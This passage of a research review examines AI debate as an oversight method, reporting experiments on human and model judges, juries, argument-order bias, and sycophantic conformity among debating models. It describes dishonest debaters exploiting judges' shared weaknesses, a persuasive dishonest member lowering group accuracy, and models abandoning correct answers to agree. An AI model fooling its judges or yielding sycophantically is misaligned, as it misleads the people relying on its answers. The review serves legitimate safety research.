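In an experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had GPT-3.5's help did no better than the model alone. The model was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not detectably different from the model's score.

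### The same debates before people and models

A separate test without a debate, like the one Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, measures judges' baseline accuracy. Asking the same judge before and after a debate also shows how many wrong answers the debate corrected and how many right ones it made wrong. Carro and colleagues built their experiments around this before-and-after comparison.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments that few people know well. They also wrote a more general pair for each development, which they used to sort people by whether they started with a true or a false belief. For example, someone who believes the false general statement that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also accept the false specific statement that the United States researched supersonic passenger flight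 in the 1970s and gave up. The true statement is that it banned such flights and so restricted an existing market. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false starting beliefs roughly equal, so debate could correct some people and mislead others.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements in three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. They spoke simultaneously and could not concede. The judges were eight models and 507 people, with the people split across five conditions. No outside expert checked the statements, and at least one of the general "true" statements is debatable, namely that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

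The table shows the results for people and for the five proprietary models, which were not told what to believe. The counts are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues published.

| Judge and format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
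| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gains for people in debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant.

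Consultancy changed more people's minds than debate did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised their confidence more, from an average of 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in debates. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points between the two formats, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size, so the evidence for debate comes from how people's answers changed.

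Some of the 16-point gain may be due to chance. More people started out wrong than right, so if the 23 people who switched answers had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have switched to the right one. In fact, 19 did. Random switching would account for roughly 4 of the 16 points.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The increase was not significant, so the evidence for carry-over is weak.

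#### How the starting point affects the result

The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4 is smaller than it looks. Let p be the share of judges who start out right, c the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects and a the share of right answers that judges abandon. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)c − pa

which is positive only if p is below c / (c + a). People corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones, so at those rates debate helps a group that starts below 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at almost exactly the same rate as people, but it corrected only 18% of its wrong ones. Its break-even point is 63%, and it started at 85%.

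If people had started at 85% and switched at the same rates, they would have lost almost 4 points. With Claude Sonnet 4's rates, a group that started at 41% would have gained about 6. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the different starting points. But the rates would probably not stay the same, because a well-informed model's errors are likely to be on harder questions, and many of the people's right answers were probably guesses that were easy to change. GPT-5.2 started high and still gained, because it abandoned so few right answers that its break-even point is 97%.

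### Small judges and the order of the arguments

Accuracy fell most for the smallest judge, Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, though only Gemma's fall was significant. The worst result thus came when the debaters were very much stronger than the judge on general benchmarks.

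Gemma's problem was mostly the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when that argument came second, so it sided with the first argument in about 70% of cases. Llama had the same weakness and was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time, respectively. Before the debate, these models had relied on what they knew about the topic, but afterwards their verdicts depended heavily on argument order, which had no connection with the truth.

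Each debate came in both orders, so a developer could ask for a verdict on each order to detect this bias, and discard verdicts that change. The 47.5% accuracy is an average over the two orders, which keeps the bias from favouring one side but doesn't improve the judge.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat, but not much, weaker than the debaters. On this reading, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and the open models were too far behind Opus. But GPT-5.2 gained even though it is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and probably closer in ability to the debaters. People gained the most, though they probably knew the least about these topics. General benchmarks also don't measure the gap in ability between critic and judge.

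### Beliefs that come from an instruction

The models' own beliefs were too accurate for Carro and colleagues to divide the models into equal groups with true and false beliefs, so the researchers assigned the beliefs. They wrote in each judge's standing instructions that it held a particular general view, such as that humans had never managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Averaged over true and false beliefs, debate significantly improved two of the five proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. For some models, however, the average combines a gain with a loss. GPT-5.2 rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when its assigned belief was true but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false. People who started with a false general belief instead improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this increase was not significant by itself and left them below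 50%.

GPT-5.2 had instructions to respond "authentically" from the assigned perspective and to rely only on that belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge. The instructions also allowed it to change its mind if it read strong enough reasons. A judge that keeps the false belief may be giving more weight to the assigned perspective than to the permission to change its mind, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is more stubborn than a person. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

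The debates may have strengthened the influence of the judge's assigned belief. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general views, so a judge could learn from the speeches which specific statement fitted its assigned view, if it had not already recognized this. That would explain why accuracy fell when the assigned belief was false and rose when it was true. Without any assigned belief, the same model corrected 13 of its 30 errors.

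People's general beliefs also matched their answers to the specific question less often, 67% of the time compared with 87% for the instructed models. A person with a false belief about an unfamiliar subject may only lack a fact that a debater can supply, whereas an instructed model often already has the fact but has been told to ignore it.

To get closer to a real belief, Carro and colleagues also changed the internal activity of the three open models. They recorded each model's activity while it answered as a character, for example someone who fears flying and distrusts scientific announcements. They calculated how this differed from its activity under its normal persona, then kept the model's activity in the direction of that difference from falling below a set level. Used alone, this method barely produced false beliefs in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma it damaged correct knowledge, reducing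 accuracy before the debate even when the intended belief was true. Neither method therefore reproduces a person's mistaken belief convincingly. The errors that models make without instructions are better evidence, but there were only 14 to 30 for each of the five proprietary models.

#### Debates about familiar controversies

The closest earlier experiment is in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman and colleagues (2025). According to Carro and colleagues, it also divided human and model judges into mainstream and sceptical groups by their prior beliefs, but its questions were about COVID-19 and climate change. Many people already have firm opinions on those subjects. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics partly because familiarity with a subject affects how strongly people favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

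People's accuracy rose more in the 2026 experiment. This may be because weak beliefs are easier to correct, or because people started with lower accuracy and so had more errors to correct. The comparison can't separate these explanations. People in the earlier experiment also judged several debates each, and what they learned in one may have affected how they judged the next.

The two experiments' results differ more sharply for model judges. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy, while Carro and colleagues found no advantage with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. In the earlier experiment, models that played a person with a given background judged more accurately than either people or models without a persona. In the later one, models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. Carro and colleagues think the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief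 overrides what a model knows. If so, a researcher could get either result by rewording an instruction, which is another reason not to treat instructed models as substitutes for human judges.

### The case for a jury

A majority vote among three independent, mostly reliable judges reduces random mistakes, and the Condorcet jury theorem extends this result to larger juries. Voting gives less protection against a trained debater, which can look for mistakes that a judge makes every time.

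According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The idea is that an argument exploiting one judge's weakness will fail against judges with different weaknesses.

Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of the false claims a debater could make. Against a single judge, a debater that tries claims at random needs about five attempts to find one the judge accepts. A majority of three judges with independent weaknesses accepts 10.4% of the false claims, so the debater needs about ten attempts. With seven such judges, the majority accepts 3.3%, and the debater needs about 30 attempts. If the judges are copies with identical weaknesses, the majority accepts 20% however many judges there are.

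A diverse jury reduces the number of false claims that a debater can get accepted, but doesn't eliminate them. It protects well against a debater that occasionally makes a false claim, but less well against one trained over thousands of attempts, because that debater can learn which kinds of claim fool the majority.

How much one bad judge can affect a panel also depends on how the panel combines opinions. In a simple vote, a bad judge has only one vote. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that if the panel averages numerical scores instead, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. Weighting votes by confidence falls between the two, because a judge that always reports high confidence gains influence whether or not it is accurate.

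### Panels of people

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether pooling people's ratings, weighting them by confidence or letting people discuss them would give AI models better training signals. Carro and colleagues' experiments with human participants provide early answers.

Grouping people who had read the same debate into threes produced 72 artificial panels. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant, but most of the improvement came from the debate. In an overlapping sample, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so combining their votes added only about 1 to 4 points.

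Confidence did carry some information. Among human judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were correct.

Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about 5 points. Other participants discussed the question with two models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant. The researchers had told each model to argue for one of the two statements, so this format was closer to a second debate than to a jury.

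### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues assigned each judge on the model panels a true or false belief so that one side outnumbered the other by one. The uniform panels contained three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges on the mixed panels came from all five proprietary models, and each had a demographic persona.

In uniform panels of three, final accuracy was 55.3% for weighted voting, 53.8% for simple voting, 50.0% for discussion that did not require consensus and 44.0% for discussion that did. Discussion with required consensus was significantly less accurate than each of the other methods. Weighted voting was also significantly more accurate than discussion without required consensus, but simple voting was not. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy under either form of voting.

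Some of the harm from forced consensus comes from the scoring. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases, or about 16 panels. Discussion turned 24 correct majorities into failures, and up to two thirds of those failures may have been deadlocks rather than panels agreeing on a wrong answer. A system that passes deadlocked cases to a person would lose fewer correct answers.

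Judges still appeared to be under strong pressure to conform to the majority. Without a consensus rule, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. With the rule, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were significant.

Whether the minority was right mattered in a different way in each kind of panel:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
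|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, despite being slightly more confident. This difference was not significant in panels of three. In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often, and the difference was significant with seven judges but not with three. The results therefore support the claim that the larger mixed panels behaved differently, but they don't establish that falsehood is generally more persuasive in uniform panels.

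Discussion also improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. The accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after the same discussion, but this change was not significant. Before the discussion, the debate had lowered the mixed panels' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, also not a significant change, so they gained only 3 points over the whole procedure.

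The variety of models may not have caused the difference, since the mixed panels also had personas. Judges in these panels also adopted their assigned false beliefs least well. Some of the judges that were supposed to be wrong may have only partly followed their instructions, and so needed little persuading.

#### Shared errors

Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy in any of these panels. Voudouris, Witte and Akata would expect this for uniform panels, but it is a weak test of their argument. Carro and colleagues deliberately gave most judges in half the panels the same false belief, which a majority vote could not have corrected.

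Tests in which the judges are not assigned beliefs provide better evidence of shared errors. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models judge whether other models' solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct in *SLMJURY*. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. They then tried every possible jury of three from the five best judges. If three judges are each right 89% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority should be right about 97% of the time, but voting added only 0.06 points.

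*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested models that grade written responses, also found that judges shared errors. None of its juries reliably beat their most accurate member. A specialised judging model called Jev was confidently wrong on 83 items, and the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. The answer key may be wrong on some of those 82, but on the rest a jury of different models would have made the same mistake as Jev.

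Laddha and colleagues found that letting judges argue with one another reduced accuracy in every configuration they tested, both with different models and with three copies of one model. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. The judges could see the reference answer throughout, so they mostly had to compare two answers, and discussion had little to uncover. The result may not apply to questions where a judge has no answer to check against.

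In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied bias rather than accuracy in panels of model judges, testing the effects of answer order, length, written reasoning and majority opinion. When the judges debated, these biases rose sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds. Panels were more resistant when another model reviewed the judges' separate judgements instead. Adding one judge corrected for bias helped the debating panels considerably, but the reviewed panels less.

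This fits the results for Gemma and Llama, which both favoured the argument that came first. A panel containing both would have two judges with the same bias, and discussion between them would reinforce it. A jury needs judges with different weaknesses, and different developers or model names don't guarantee that. Anyone building a jury can test for shared weaknesses by giving candidate judges the same false arguments and counting how often they accept the same ones.

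Carro and colleagues tested voting only with copies of one model, so they did not test the most promising design, independent votes from a mixed panel. Their debaters also defended fixed statements and were never trained against the judges. Juries are meant to resist debaters that search for a judge's weak points. Testing this would require training debaters against a mixed panel and measuring whether they take longer to learn to fool it than to fool its best member alone.

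## Sycophancy, conformity and justified changes of mind

In a peer debate, the group can improve on its opening vote only if some members change their answers. Whether a change is justified depends on why the model made it. The model may have read a good argument, followed the majority, or favored agreement over accuracy. It may also have answered differently only because it was asked again.

### One message, four explanations

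Take the cyclist again, who rides up a hill at 10 km/h and back at 30 km/h. This time, suppose that model B opens with 20 km/h, while A and C open with the right answer, 15. A supports it with the example of the 30-kilometre road. In the next round, B writes that it has reviewed the other solutions, that the slow leg takes longer, and that its updated answer is 15. Any of these could have produced that message:

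- Justified change: B used A's example to check its own answer and found the mistake. Without the example, it would have kept 20.
- Conformity: B moved because both of the others said 15. It would have moved to 25 if they had both said 25.
- Sycophantic agreement: B adopted the others' answer for the sake of agreement. It would have kept 20 in a secret vote.
- Self-revision: B would have written 15 if someone had asked it to answer again, with nothing new to read.

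We can't tell from B's remark about the slow leg why it adopted 15, because a model can adopt an answer for one reason and then write a different, sound explanation for it. We also can't tell from 15 being correct, since a model that always follows the majority will often be right.

Conformity isn't always a mistake either. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, borrow a distinction from social psychology. In informational conformity, a participant treats others' opinions as evidence about the right answer, which can be rational. In normative conformity, it goes along with them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, which is sycophancy toward a group.

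### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation implies how the model would have behaved in other circumstances, so researchers can test the explanations by starting the same model from the same opening answer several times and varying what it reads.

| What the model reads before answering again | What a change of answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Only its own earlier answer | Self-revision |
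| Solutions to unrelated problems | Self-revision, or disruption by the extra text |
| The others' answers, without reasons | Conformity or sycophantic agreement, if the model is stable alone |
| The others' answers, with reasons | A response to the reasons, if the bare answers had no effect |
| The others' answers, with either a secret or a public vote | Sycophantic agreement, if the model yields only in public |

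Even a change that passes all these tests may not be justified. The controls can show that an argument persuaded the model, but a fallacy can persuade it too, so someone still has to check the argument.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A fair control therefore has to use the same request as the debate.

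Bito and colleagues tested whether models conform more when their votes are public. Each model took part in an imaginary meeting to choose either a banana or an apple to display in a room. The prompt assigned it a preference and said that the people it had consulted preferred the other fruit. Four of six models went along with the others more often when the prompt said that everyone would see how they voted. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation, or that the group would go on working together. Making the vote public gives a model no information about which fruit is better, so informational conformity can't explain the difference. But the models may have been acting out how a person would behave in such a meeting, in which case the results are weaker evidence about what they do with a mathematics problem.

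### How many changes come from the peers

Hao and colleagues applied three of these controls to a debate among five copies of GPT-4o. The copies answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Complete records exist for 1,040 of those, which gives 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. Every copy then answered again three times, each time from the same starting point: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers with reasons.

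The researchers applied the categories in order. If a copy changed its answer when alone, the case counts as self-revision, whatever the copy did in the other conditions. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, the case counts as "strict conformity". If it adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasons, the case goes into a separate category.

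| Kind of case | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Changed after seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Changed only after reading reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer with no peers. More than half of the changes made after seeing the others' answers came from copies that also changed when alone. Without this control, all of those changes would have looked like the peers' influence.

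The changes that required reasons were no better than the rest, and slightly more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They came from copies that hadn't changed their answers when shown only the bare answers, so they aren't a fair sample of what reasons do in general. But they do show that a change of mind can be prompted by an argument without being justified.

Peers can correct a mistake only if one of them has the right answer. Among the copies that were wrong and stable when alone, 49% had no such peer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong copies with the same number of supporters, and counted wrong copies only if a peer had the right answer. After seeing bare answers, 33.1% of the wrong copies switched to the right answer and 24.4% of the right copies switched to a wrong one, so peer influence favoured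 the right answer, though not by much.

Copies that had the right answer but no supporters gave it up in 68% of cases after seeing the others' answers, and in 96% after also reading their reasons. Those with three supporters gave it up about 6% of the time in both conditions.

#### The effect on the vote

On the disputed questions, individual copies were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasons. Reading reasons gave the group's vote no such advantage. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% after either procedure. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading reasons corrected 107 group answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens. An individual correction changes the vote only if it tips the majority, so a copy that joins a majority that is already right improves its own score but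 not the group's.

#### Wrong arguments

Hao and colleagues also tested what makes a model adopt a wrong answer. They took 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed susceptible, told each model it had previously given the right answer, and showed it one peer's wrong answer. The figures are the percentages of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer offers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
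|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The selection inflates these rates, particularly GPT-4o's, but rates within each column can still be compared. All three models yielded more often to a wrong argument about the question than to generic text. They apparently responded to the argument's content without reliably detecting that it was wrong. GPT-4o also yielded more often to generic text than to a bare claim, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash yielded more often to the bare claim.

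#### Limits of a single rerun

One rerun can't fully rule out chance. Suppose a copy gives its original answer 80% of the time and a peer's answer 20% of the time, whatever it is shown. In 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), it will keep its answer when alone and then switch after seeing the peers' answers. Those cases count as strict conformity even though the peers had no effect. The reported rate, 29.3% of the copies that were stable alone, probably includes some such changes. Several reruns of each condition would give a better estimate.

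The rates also vary greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see the other copies' answers, so debate can also make a model's answers more stable. All these debates had one round, used copies of a single model, and tested multiple-choice questions.

### Measuring the collapse of disagreement

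Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between models as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of each participant's role in the debate. A sycophantic debater drops a right answer to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished response without assessing it. The definition refers to a motive, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers measured outcomes.

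Two measures start from debates in which the models disagree and at least one of them is right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that do not end with every model giving the right answer. The negative agreement rate is meant to capture how often a model abandons a right answer during a disagreement, but the published formula gives something slightly different, the share of these debates in which no model has the right answer one round later.

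Suppose three models hold six such debates, each with one round of discussion:

| Debate | Models right at the start | Models right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Debates 4, 5 and 6 do not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer, so the disagreement collapse rate is 3/6, or 50%. Only debate 6 starts with a right answer and ends with none, so the formula gives a negative agreement rate of 1/6, or 17%. Of the ten models that were right at the start, one (10%) switched to a wrong answer, assuming no model in debates 4 and 5 changed its answer. A majority vote would have been right in four debates at the start and in five at the end. Debate can therefore help even when the collapse rate is 50%, because the measure counts unresolved disagreement as collapse.

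Yao and colleagues ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, debates between two models without a judge had collapse rates of 80% to 86% and were less accurate than the better model alone. With three models, the rates fell to between 43% and 52%, and accuracy was about the same as a single model's. On MMLU-Pro, three-model debates were 2 to 7 points more accurate than the better model alone. The researchers did not compare these debates with a vote, so the gain may have come from having three answers instead of one.

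Adding a judge to two copies of Qwen reduced the collapse rate on CommonsenseQA from 82% to 41%, but raised accuracy by only three points. Some of the drop in collapse rate is automatic, because a judge has to choose an answer, which settles any disagreement.

To connect collapse with sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each model from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echo. The scores correlated strongly with the negative agreement rate on CommonsenseQA (r = 0.90). But GPT-5-mini had only the transcript, which is not enough to distinguish between the four explanations for B's message. The researchers also instructed it to look for models that had changed their responses to match the others. A model that often abandons its answer will tend to score high on both measures, so some of the correlation comes from how the measures are defined.

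#### Agreeable and combative debaters

Yao and colleagues also wrote eight versions of a debater's instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. They tried every pairing, and the worst results usually came from pairs of highly agreeable models. The best pairs were less agreeable overall and often combined a troublemaker with a peacemaker, the mix the researchers recommend.

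However, the evidence for the mix is thin. When two copies of Qwen debated CommonsenseQA questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across pairings, compared with 83.6% without special instructions. The best pairing answered only three more questions correctly out of 1,221, and it was the best of dozens tried on the same questions. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and the best result came from two troublemakers rather than a mix. Qwen alone scored 85.5%, better than any of these pairs. The results are better evidence against making every debater agreeable than for any particular combination. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

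### Ten groups of three small models

Wynn and colleagues studied debate in groups whose members differ in ability. They formed every possible group of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed here from most to least able. The table shows how many percentage points each group's majority vote gained or lost over two rounds of debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
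| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 1 GPT, 1 Llama, 1 Mistral | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |

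All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, while six gained on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. One likely reason is that a reader can check a calculation line by line but has little to check in an argument about whether a worn-out product "falls apart" or "disintegrates". Many of the individual changes are no larger than their margins of error. The groups shared questions and models, so the ten losses on CommonsenseQA are not ten independent results, though together they look more convincing than any single change.

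A weak member can harm a group by lowering its opening vote and by making the discussion more damaging. Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral lowered the opening vote on MMLU from 61.6% to 51.8%. Discussion then lowered the mixed group's accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the three Llamas. The mixed group finished at 43.6%, below the 55.6% that one Llama scored alone. Adding a Mistral affected two GPTs much less, and two Llamas gained from debating with a GPT on two of the three tasks. Capable members can also do damage. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that a single persuasive but dishonest member can lower a group's accuracy.

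Wynn and colleagues also found that models most often abandoned a right answer when no other member shared it, and did so less often as more members agreed with them. They take this as a sign of social influence, but rational participants would show the same pattern, since an answer that nobody else shares is more likely to be wrong. The experiment had no condition in which each model reconsidered alone, so it can't show how many of the changes the models would have made on their own. The models are old and small by current standards, each task had only 100 questions (drawn afresh for each of five runs), and the debates lasted two rounds.

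### High agreement and low accuracy

Bertalanič and Fortuna did include such a condition, and another in which the copies read solutions to unrelated problems. In their most striking case, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics, logic, econometrics and accounting. They measured agreement as the average share of copies that gave the group's most common answer.

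| Condition after the last round | Agreement | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 90.1% | 60.7% |
| Reading solutions to unrelated problems | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Self-correction alone | 81.7% | 66.7% |

The debating copies agreed more than the self-correcting ones but were right less often. Agreement was already 87.2% before the copies read one another's answers, so most of it did not come from the debate. Debate raised it by about 3 points, while self-correction lowered it by more than 5. Debate mainly kept the copies' answers from diverging, and in this test divergence was useful. But self-correction's advantage did not hold when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. Debate then scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, a difference well within chance.

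The paper's measure of "modal sycophancy" needs the same caution. It counts every copy whose answer matches the peers' most common answer, including copies that held that answer from the start. It reached 85.5% in this case, but opening agreement was 87.2%, so copies that ignored one another would have scored about as high. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 97.4%, among the highest in the study, in a round in which it changed only 2.2% of its answers.

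The rate at which copies abandon right answers is a better guide. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, copies of Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in debate, 6.2% when self-correcting alone and 7.1% after reading unrelated solutions, so peer pressure can explain almost none of the loss. The vote was right 58.8% of the time after debate, 61.0% after self-correction and 63.2% after unrelated solutions. Debate may therefore have lowered accuracy more by leaving mistakes uncorrected than by making copies give up right answers.

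Ministral-3-8B failed differently on the same problems. In debate it abandoned 70% of its right answers, but agreement was lower than after self-correction (42% against 55%), whereas conformity would have raised it. Its vote was right 48.3% of the time after self-correction, 31.3% after unrelated solutions and 20.7% after debate. Extra text of any kind seems to have confused the model, and the peers' solutions confused it most.

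#### Models that reason before answering

These results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate raised accuracy on the exam questions from 86% in the opening vote to 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction, but they tested only 100 questions. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. When they disagreed at first, the debate corrected far more errors than it created. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models hold their initial beliefs more firmly. This makes them less likely to agree too quickly, but it isn't an advantage in itself because they also hold on to wrong answers.

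### Whether training on human approval is the cause

Many researchers, including Yao and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues, and Bertalanič and Fortuna, suggest that sycophantic agreement between models may come from RLHF, because the habit of agreeing with human raters carries over to other models. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a version of this as a "plausible mechanism", in which models rewarded for deferring to whatever is in the prompt may also defer to opinions that appear there. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that agreeing with a user and agreeing with a majority are the same failure, in which social signals outweigh the model's own information.

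The debate experiments don't test this explanation, because none of them includes a version of a model from before such training. Wynn and colleagues came closest when they told the models that they would receive a payoff only for right answers. The models abandoned right answers just as often, and in many cases more often. This could be because the instruction was too weak to overcome a habit of trying to please one another, or because the models were already trying to be right and misjudged the arguments.

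In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models yield because they are unsure rather than sycophantic. They asked a model each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) to see how much its answers varied. They then had it choose an answer, suggested a different, incorrect one, and asked whether it would switch. On economics questions, seven models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when all their earlier answers had agreed, and 37.6% of the time when those answers had varied. On medical diagnosis, the figures were closer, at 29.0% and 39.6%.

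Uncertainty clearly makes models more likely to yield, but they also yielded when their answers had never varied. Guo and colleagues attribute those cases to approval training, and the extra switching by unsure models to gaps in their knowledge. Their data can't establish that division because they tested no models from before approval training, and the training might also make an unsure model more willing to yield. The suggestion also came from a user, and a model may defer more to a user than to another model.

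Comparisons between different developers' models are weaker evidence still. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity in simulated social situations was 64% for GPT-4o-mini, 79% for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper infers that training methods matter more than capability. That may be true, but these models differ in far more than how their developers used human ratings.

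*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a direct comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to do what a prompt says, which is a separate possible cause of conformity. The debate prompt that Wynn and colleagues took from Du and colleagues asks for an updated answer, so a model that changes its answer may simply be following instructions. To isolate the effect of training on human preferences, researchers would need versions saved just before and just after that training, and prompts that do not invite a change.

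### When following the majority is rational

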